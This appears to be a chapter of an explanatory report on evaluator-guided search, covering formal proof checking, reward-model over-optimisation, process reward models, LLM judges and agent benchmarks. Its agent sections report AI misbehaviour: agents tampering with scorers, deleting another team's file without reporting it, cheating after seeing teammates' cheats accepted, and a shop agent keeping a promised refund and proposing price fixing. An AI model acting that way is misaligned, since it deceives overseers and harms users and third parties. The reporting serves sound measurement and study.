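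The value of this method varied widely across the Olympiad problems. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth, which was the hardest. It could not disprove the other 93% within ten minutes, so the search did not identify them as wrong.

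Failed proof attempts don't show whether a statement is false or just hard to prove, so the program that assigns training problems has to allow for both. According to the supplement to the paper by Hubert and colleagues, a statement starts with a budget of 250 simulations, which grows by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000. After eight attempts without success, the statement's priority falls to a tenth of the normal level.

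### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement expresses what its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For a given even number n, the first line below is a correct translation and the second is not:

```
∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
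∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → p + q = n
```

The first line means that there are numbers p and q that are both prime and add up to n. The second line replaces one "and" sign with an arrow, so it means that there are numbers p and q such that, *if* both are prime, they add up to n. Choosing 4 for both p and q proves this for every n, because 4 isn't prime and, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean would accept this, but the proof wouldn't establish Goldbach's conjecture.

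A mistranslation can also make a true theorem false. Fermat's Last Theorem is that, for any power of 3 or more, no two *positive* whole numbers raised to that power add up to a third raised to the same power. Xena gives a Lean version that omits "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version has a counterexample and Lean would accept a disproof of it.

Hubert and colleagues had to correct such errors in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems written in Lean. Some of its statements were false, and others had contradictory hypotheses. Anything follows from contradictory hypotheses, so a program can prove those statements without solving the intended problem.

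Search can make the problem worse. Suppose a user submits ten translations of a difficult theorem and accepts the first one that AlphaProof proves. If one translation contains a slip like the arrow above, AlphaProof will probably prove the flawed translation first because it is much easier. The user has then selected for the mistake, even though the proof is valid.

### The October 2026 manuscripts

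On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction the other two depended on, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

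About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but Xena confirms that the three withdrawn papers did not, so their withdrawal is not evidence against Lean. Lean would not have accepted a formal proof containing the faulty step. For manuscripts without Lean code, confidence depends on people or learned graders reading the written argument.

Lean code also does not guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been formally verified. Xena examined 290 theorems that came with code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not the full conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

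Xena's first test for AI-generated Lean code is to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper. An expert can often do this quickly, as with the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The comparison is much harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 additional lines of code. A mistake in any relevant definition could change what the statement means.

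The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The definitions that determine the statement's meaning take up about 5,600 lines, and according to the Xena post, nobody is known to have carefully checked all the exceptional groups among them. The post treats the proof itself as the strongest evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. This is reasonable, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. The argument doesn't work in general, because a mistake can also make a statement easier to prove, as it did in the faulty Goldbach statement.

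Another test is to compile the code, which means having Lean run and check it. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author would not make any claim about the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) stated on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that many of these checks were still unfinished, but that there was no reason to expect failures.

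The scope of a formal proof also matters for more recent results. In December 2026 OpenAI released six manuscripts about exotic four-spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere in topology but not in smooth structure. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture holds that no such spaces exist, so one example would disprove it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build report records that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. That proof does not establish the manuscripts' broader claims, including that infinitely many such spaces exist.

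### Choosing what to prove

Lean doesn't indicate which statements are worth proving. It accepts any correct proof, whether of 2 + 2 = 4 or of a major conjecture. AlphaProof's training program rates statements for "interestingness", but the rating measures only how useful they are for training. A statement counts as interesting if AlphaProof has rarely attempted it, or has succeeded in some recent attempts and failed in others. Hubert and colleagues consider it an open question how to give AI a sense of mathematical taste or beauty.

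Lean also doesn't measure whether a proof helps anyone understand the result. AlphaProof's reward favours proofs with few steps, and the published examples are dense and hard to follow. Several use "and" as a variable name. This doesn't affect whether Lean accepts a proof, but a mathematician who wanted to learn from the proof would have to rewrite it.

The choice of statements matters in practice now that AI can produce formal proofs in bulk. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics in Lean, but warn against formalising everything as fast as possible. They argue that doing this badly would at best waste resources and more likely cause lasting damage.

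OpenAI's model started from about 4,000 open problems that mathematicians had already decided were worth solving, so it mostly did not have to select worthwhile problems itself. It solved or made progress on 372 of them.

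## Language-model search with a learned evaluator

Lean can check a formal proof, but most of what people ask language models to write has no such checker, so a search over ordinary text usually has to rely on a learned evaluator. Researchers can measure how much accuracy this loses by running the search on problems whose answers they know, letting it choose by the evaluator's score alone, and comparing its choices with the correct answers.

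The simplest such search is *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes n separate answers to a question, a reward model scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. *Over-optimisation* means selecting so strongly for a proxy that true quality levels off or falls.

### When more samples make the answer worse

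Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers, and then used the smaller models to select the highest-scoring of n answers. As n grew, the gold score of the selected answers rose at first and later fell.

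For best-of-n, they found that a simple formula fits the gold score, measured as a gain over the original model:

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's original distribution. For best-of-n, this divergence depends only on n:

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

If an answer outscores a share u of the model's answers, best-of-n returns it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as often as the model would produce it without selection. Averaging the natural logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers gives the formula.

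The constant α sets the initial gain from selection, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the divergence is 4 and n is about 147.

| Samples | Divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
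| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, the first 16 samples provide 90% of the possible gain, and the decline after the peak is slow. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from data on up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more selection was possible before the decline began.

Random error in the scores cannot explain the decline. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the apparent gain, such as half when quality and noise have equal variance. Selection then helps less than the scores suggest, but it never makes answers worse on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better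 in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps.

This can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences.

### How much selection the data will support

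A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and this limits how much any search can gain from it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the limit for a simplified case in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the average gain over the original model cannot exceed

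σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about the rest. The best the search can do is find the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of a group of bell-curve draws grows very slowly with the size of the group.

Even if every answer were relevant (p = 1), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests that the useful number of samples should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, because the divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1.

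Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 samples per question. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, log M explained 99.0%, and the square root of M explained only 80.3%. The results hardly distinguish between the first two forms, but growth is clearly very slow under either.

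A different selection rule can avoid the decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods, including best-of-n, and proposes tuning the strength of selection to stop near the peak. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method which treats uncertain scores pessimistically does not get worse as n grows. In experiments in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), ordinary best-of-n rose and fell while another pessimistic method kept improving. The same paper criticises methods that favour familiar answers because they reject some slightly unusual answers that are better.

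These remedies keep a large search from doing harm, but they do not supply the missing information about which unusual answers are good. The gold models are also only substitutes for human judgement, and Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intended.

### Scoring one step at a time

Best-of-n sampling scores only finished answers, whereas AlphaZero evaluates positions during a game. The nearest equivalent for text is a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a partial solution. A search can use these scores to drop a bad line of reasoning early.

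Training such a model requires a label for every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, an automatic method for labelling steps in problems with a known answer. A language model writes several completions of the solution from a given step, and the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the correct answer. The labels therefore come from the known answer, as AlphaZero's come from the game's result, and need no human judgement.

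The labels can still be wrong. Suppose a sound step leads to the right answer in only 10% of completions. With eight completions, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all of them fail and the step gets the label "incorrect". A faulty step can also pass if a completion happens to repair the mistake.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether scoring each step of a solution makes tree search worthwhile. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model and its matching process reward model, which scores the steps, on 23 collections of mathematics problems. Beam search keeps a few of the highest-scoring partial solutions, extends each in several ways and repeats. Their version of Monte Carlo tree search completes partial solutions and averages the reward model's scores for the results. Greedy best-first search always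 extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common of 8 answers, no evaluator | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

Monte Carlo tree search generated about 11 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time) as best-of-8 and was no more accurate. The small differences between these two methods and beam search were not statistically significant. Monte Carlo tree search's whole deficit came from one collection of science and mathematics questions, on which it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Over the other 22 collections, it averaged 73.0% to best-of-8's 72.6%, a small gain for about 11 times as much text.

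The step scores became less reliable further from the end of a solution. Near the end, their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5, and ten steps earlier it was about 0.37. Greedy best-first search depends most directly on these early scores, and it often failed to finish a solution. Choosing the best of 20 candidates at each step was no better than choosing the best of six.

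### Errors in grading written mathematics

In the same study, at least one of the eight solutions was right for 79.8% of problems on average, but the reward model, a learned grader, picked a right one for only 72.7%. It therefore missed about one in eleven of the problems where it had a correct solution to choose. Taking the most common answer, with no grader, did almost as well as using the reward model.

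The loss was larger on harder and less familiar problems. On MATH, one of the two collections used to train the reward model, a correct solution was available for 92.3% of problems and best-of-8 returned one for 88.2%. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the figures were 61.9% and 48.4%, so the reward model picked a wrong solution for more than a fifth of the problems where a correct one was available.

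These error rates are for problems with a short final answer, where researchers can check the grader automatically. A written proof has no such answer, so its grader must decide whether every step follows, and measuring the grader's mistakes takes expert readers or a formal version of the proof. A search that produces many proofs and returns the one with the highest grade will also favour proofs with errors the grader tends to overlook.

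### Selection at every step

Joo and Klabjan (2026) explain in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* why step-by-step search can be more fragile than best-of-n. At each step, the search tends to keep the candidates that the evaluator overrates most. If it drops every partial solution that could still succeed, later steps can't recover one, so the risk compounds with each step. With a 3% risk per step, a viable solution would survive 20 steps only 54% of the time. Their proof covers searches that keep one or several candidates and assumes independent errors, as the calculations for invented games did.

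The alternatives in a text search are also less varied than they look. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, compared different continuations of the same partial solution to school mathematics problems. Most pairs were nearly identical in meaning, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between their embeddings (the maximum is 1). An evaluator that misjudges one continuation will probably misjudge its near-copies too, so a wider search adds few independent judgments. KataGo's search had the same problem with the rings.

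Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to keep partial solutions that score well and differ from one another. Their search maximises

total score − B × √(sum of similarities over all pairs kept)

where each solution also counts as paired with itself, and B reflects how unreliable the scores seem. Suppose B is 0.3 and the search can keep two candidates. Two identical ones with scores of 0.80 and 0.79 are worth 1.59 − 0.3 × √4 = 0.99. Two completely different ones with scores of 0.80 and 0.70 are worth 1.50 − 0.3 × √2 = 1.08, so the search keeps the different pair despite its lower total score.

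The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for two small language models.

| Language model | Candidates | Best-of-n | Ordinary step-level search | Search that favours variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

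Joo and Klabjan tested two language models on four sets of problems, and ordinary step-level search improved in all eight cases when the number of candidates rose from 16 to 64. With 16 candidates, it beat best-of-n in only one case and lost in six. With 64, it won in four and lost in three. More step-level search therefore does not always make results worse, although over-optimisation may set in with searches larger than these.

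Which tree search works best also varies. Huang, Lyu and colleagues used a reward model to guide the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, where beam search scored 33.3% and Monte Carlo tree search 16.0%. With a smaller Llama model on MATH-500, Monte Carlo tree search did better, scoring 63.0% to beam search's 59.3%. Thirty problems are too few to say much about either method, but the reversal is a reason not to generalise from one model and one set of scores.

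### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek tried step-level reward models and Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model R1, but abandoned both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, summarises the company's reasons. The search space of text is exponentially larger than that of chess. DeepSeek limited how many ways the search could extend each point, but this could trap the model in solutions that were only locally best. DeepSeek also struggled to train an evaluator fine-grained enough to guide the search, so it did not reproduce AlphaZero's cycle of repeated improvement.

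The step-level reward models failed for related reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also found that a learned step-level reward led to *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained learns to score well without doing the task well.

DeepSeek instead trained a model using exact checks on its results, without search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of a first version, R1-Zero, which wrote 16 attempts at each problem. Simple rules checked the final answers or ran the code against tests, and training reinforced the attempts that succeeded. Another reward covered only the format. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model learned to recheck its work and try other approaches within a single answer.

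DeepSeek did use learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no rule could score. It confined the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as an example of a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build, and calls longer training on such tasks an open challenge.

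One company's early attempts do not prove that tree search over text must fail. AlphaProof searches over tactics written as text, but Lean specifies exactly where each tactic begins and ends and what remains to be proved, which DeepSeek found hard to define. DeepSeek also had this difficulty on problems whose final answers it could check, so an exact check of the final answer did not by itself give the search a good evaluator for partial solutions.

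### A critic that helped

Results from September 2026 are more favourable to tree search. In *OPTS-TTPO*, Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe a search that starts from complete attempts. The evaluator, which they call a *critic*, estimates the point in an attempt where the model could most improve on what it did. The search returns to that point and has the model write new continuations.

They first tested the search on 32 small invented decision trees for which they could calculate every value exactly. For each of two versions of the search, they made 1,920 comparisons between one search budget and the next larger one, and the larger budget always did better. They also proved that it always will when values are exact and actions have no random effects.

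They then replaced the exact values with a learned critic and the trees with mathematics problems for a language model. Average results again improved as the budget grew, though not at every step on every set of problems. With 15 rounds of extra search, the expected true return rose by 0.025 when the search had only the critic, and by 0.119 when it could also use exact verdicts on finished answers.

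Lu and colleagues also compared the search with independent attempts using equal compute on 902 problems. Without access to verdicts, the search took a majority vote among the answers its critic favoured. With eight attempts, it was right on 66.5% of problems, compared with 65.5% for a vote among independent attempts. With 128 attempts, the figures were 67.9% and 66.9%. The critic's advantage is small, but it did not disappear with more attempts. It is more impressive in terms of compute, since eight guided attempts were nearly as accurate as 128 independent ones.

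Lu and colleagues trained that critic together with the language model on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Training on the search's results also raised the average accuracy of four language models, tested without search, by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points, and this too relied on checkable answers. The experiment therefore supports using a learned critic after ground truth has corrected it, on problems similar to those it trained on, but it does not test a critic that learned only from opinions.

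DeepSeek's experience suggests that exact verdicts in training are not enough on their own, but a search can do some good without them. The reward models of Gao and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues learned only from pairwise preferences, and moderate selection with them still raised the gold score. Exact verdicts also make it possible to correct the critic later. On a mathematics problem, someone can check the answers that a larger search finds and retrain the critic on its mistakes, whereas a new label for an essay is another opinion.

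### Judges that go round in circles

Many systems use a language model to choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each answer separately. Unlike numerical scores, these pairwise choices may not form a ranking, because the model may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such circles by having a judge compare three language models' answers, in pairs, on a wide range of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the verdicts were circular on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in both cases, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. Both judges are several years behind the best models of late 2026, so current rates may well be lower.

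The order of the answers partly caused the circular verdicts, because judges often favour an answer for its position. Xu and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. For stronger judges, this reduced the effect of position more than random ordering did, but some circular verdicts remained. *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes removing circular verdicts from a judge's training data, notes that trying six prompt templates for the judge brought only limited improvement.

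If a judge's preferences are circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the result depends on how the search compares the candidates. If it keeps the current winner and compares it with the next candidate, the last candidate always wins. In the order A, B, C, for example, A beats B and then C beats A, so the search returns C. A search that continues until no known candidate beats the current one would never stop.

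A round-robin tournament, in which every candidate meets every other, removes the dependence on order. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better than B, B a 60% chance against C, and C a 55% chance against A. Adding up each candidate's chances gives a definite ranking:

| Candidate | Total | Place |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 + 0.45 = 1.35 | 1 |
| C | 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95 | 2 |
| B | 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 | 3 |

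This ranking is a case of imposed coherence. It contradicts the judge's verdict in two of the three pairs, and it depends on which candidates the search generated. Without B, C would have beaten A. In chess, extra candidates may change which move the program picks, but they don't change the true value of any move. Here, adding the losing answer B changes which of the other two is "better", and the judge's verdicts contain no further information that would settle which one is.

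A search can also go wrong because its evaluator is sensitive to wording. Suppose one plan deserves a score of 0.60 and another 0.50, and wording shifts the evaluator's scores randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the search generates one description of the better plan and 100 of the worse one, the highest score among those 100 will be about 0.63 on average. The search will usually choose the worse plan because having more descriptions gives it more chances of a high score. Averaging the scores for each plan would prevent this, provided the program can recognise which descriptions refer to the same plan.

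Developers sometimes reduce inconsistency in the labels before training the evaluator on them. To train R1's helpfulness model, DeepSeek had a language model judge each pair of answers four times in random order, averaged the verdicts and discarded pairs with close scores. Discarding these pairs removes many unreliable labels, but it also removes examples of the fine distinctions the evaluator has to make once a search has rejected the obviously bad answers. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were most often circular when it compared answers from similar models.

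Xu and colleagues used round-robin tournaments to rank 20 language models. Averaged over all the instructions, the judge's preferences no longer formed cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But the usual method, which compares every model with one fixed opponent, still produced rankings that depended on the opponent. The tournaments raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

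## Agents on practical tasks: tests, profit and human judgement

An *agent* here means a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. A program that picks the wrong essay from a hundred drafts can go back and choose another, but an agent often cannot do this because each action changes the situation in which it takes the next one. The measure of success also depends on the task. Programming can be judged by tests, running a shop by profit, and freelance work by whether the client accepts it.

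### Code that passes its tests

A software test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. The comparison is exact, but it covers only the cases the author thought of. Tests are a proxy for what maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, want from a change, which is that it fixes the problem, breaks nothing else and leaves the code readable.

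METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with maintainers' judgement on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted. The maintainers, who did not know which changes came from AI, accepted only 68% of the human ones, so their judgement is a noisy standard. Even after METR scaled the agents' results to allow for this, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

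The opposite error, where tests reject acceptable work, was rarer. The maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found this error in only one. But OpenAI has warned that tests from a project's history can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular fix.

METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

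More attempts against the same tests would not close the gap, because retrying removes only the failures that the tests can detect. Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts pass the tests and are acceptable, another 20% pass but are not acceptable, and 60% fail. Trying up to ten times and submitting the first attempt that passes would raise the agent's pass rate from 40% to 99.4%, but it would submit acceptable code only 49.7% of the time.

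Better checks help. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark on which a solution passes only if it has no fault that would lead a maintainer to block it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote for each task, including whether the code follows the project's conventions. Cognition reports 81% fewer false passes than on an earlier benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Each task took about 40 hours to prepare, far too long for the everyday requests that an agent receives.

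### How often agents cheat

An agent can also pass a check by interfering with it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a store of build files shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

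The table combines figures from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
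| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All these models faced the same scenarios, so the differences must come mainly from the models. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Unlike a chess program, an agent in these scenarios can get the score without doing the task, and the task does not determine whether the agent will pursue the score or the task itself.

A low rate in one set of scenarios may not hold in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Cheating also carried over to a new problem, at a rate of 70% among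 agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

Measured cheating rates also depend on how much of the cheating is detected. The UK's AI Security Institute has a language model read the record of each run, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can detect their use. This provides ground truth about the planted loopholes, but not about any others an agent finds.

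### A shop's profit

Profit does not depend on an agent's opinion of its own work, but it is known only late. A shop's bank balance at the end of the year reflects thousands of decisions and does not show which ones made or lost money. The same problem arose with Pinon and colleagues' combined logic puzzles.

Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, tests agents on a task of this kind. An agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of about $2,200, but its worst run ended below the starting $500.

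The individual decisions were easy, but the agents failed because they lost track of the overall task. In one run, the agent tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived, concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI. These breakdowns did not tend to begin when the agent's working memory filled up, so running out of memory does not explain them.

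Anthropic tried the same thing with a real shop. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small store in the company's San Francisco office, and the store lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told some of them to pay into an account that did not exist. At one point it insisted that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

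In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before it quoted a customer. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped much less.

Later agents also kept to the task better in simulation, but one made its profit in ways few shop owners would approve of. Vending-Bench 2 lasts for a simulated year, and its instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its final bank balance. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported an average final balance of about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. The agent promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. In a version with competing agents, it proposed fixing prices.

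More computation did not always help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 notes that the model did best on Vending-Bench at its "high" effort setting, not at the maximum.

### Freelance work and the client's verdict

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of paid projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Some of the failed work was inconsistent, such as a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

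Progress since then has been fast. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

No program can check most of this work, and the judges see it only when it is finished, so the agent has to rely on its own idea of what a client would accept. The results show that this idea is now good enough for about two projects in five, but not how much an agent's work would vary if it repeated the same project. The judges' verdicts are also inexact. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their projects had already adopted.

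### Searching when actions are final

A search like AlphaZero's has to be able to try an action, see what follows and return to where it started.

An agent that runs a shop cannot do this with real actions. Once it has emailed a supplier, it can send a correction, but it cannot find out what the supplier would have done without the first email. It can instead predict the reply with a learned model of the world, but that model may be least accurate for unfamiliar plans, as MuZero's was.

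Even with accurate predictions, the choice of plan would still depend on the evaluator. A search over next month's orders ends in more estimates rather than a terminal state like the checkmate that corrected the overrated chess move. If the evaluator consistently overrates a plan, the search can't correct the error.

Some mistakes are also hard to reverse. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model classified 17.2% of them as involving destructive actions and 3.4% as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about agents that behaved well, so these figures don't show how common such incidents are.

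Software is a partial exception, because an agent can copy a project, change the copy, run it and throw it away. Looking things up is another, because searching an encyclopedia doesn't change it.

### A model that criticises its own steps

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, built a tree search for questions that need several look-ups in Wikipedia, such as where the director of a certain film was born. One language model plays two roles. As the generator it proposes the next step, and as the critic it scores the result. Each node in the tree holds everything the agent has found along one line of enquiry, together with a value for how close that line seems to be to an answer. The search repeats four steps:

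1. *Choose a node.* The search picks a node at random, with a probability proportional to V^(1/r), where V is the node's value and r is the share of the budget that remains.
2. *Act.* The generator makes a deduction or sends a query, which returns five passages of text.
3. *Judge the progress.* The critic estimates how much the step added, and the search adds this to the previous value. Li and colleagues chose to score the change because language models tend to be overconfident when they score their work as a whole.
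4. *Decide how to continue.* If the value passes a threshold, the model writes an answer. If the step helped but not enough, the search goes deeper. If it did not help, the search tries a different approach.

Once the search has found an answer, it also averages each node's score with those of the nodes that follow from it. At the end it returns the answer with the highest value.

The power 1/r makes the search explore less as its budget runs out. Suppose two lines of enquiry have values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget left, the search picks the better one 67% of the time. With a quarter of the budget left, the power is 4 and the search picks the better one 94% of the time.

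The table shows how often a 20-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer with up to ten look-ups, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts and a majority vote | 26.8% |
| Tree search with nodes picked at random | 21.5% |
| Tree search with the critic | 30.9% |
| Tree search with the critic and the budget rule | 38.8% |

The tree alone made the agent worse because it spread a small budget over too many unfinished lines. Adding the critic more than offset this loss, and the budget rule produced a further gain almost as large as the critic's. With five look-ups, the complete method scored 33.8%, about the same as independent attempts scored with twenty.

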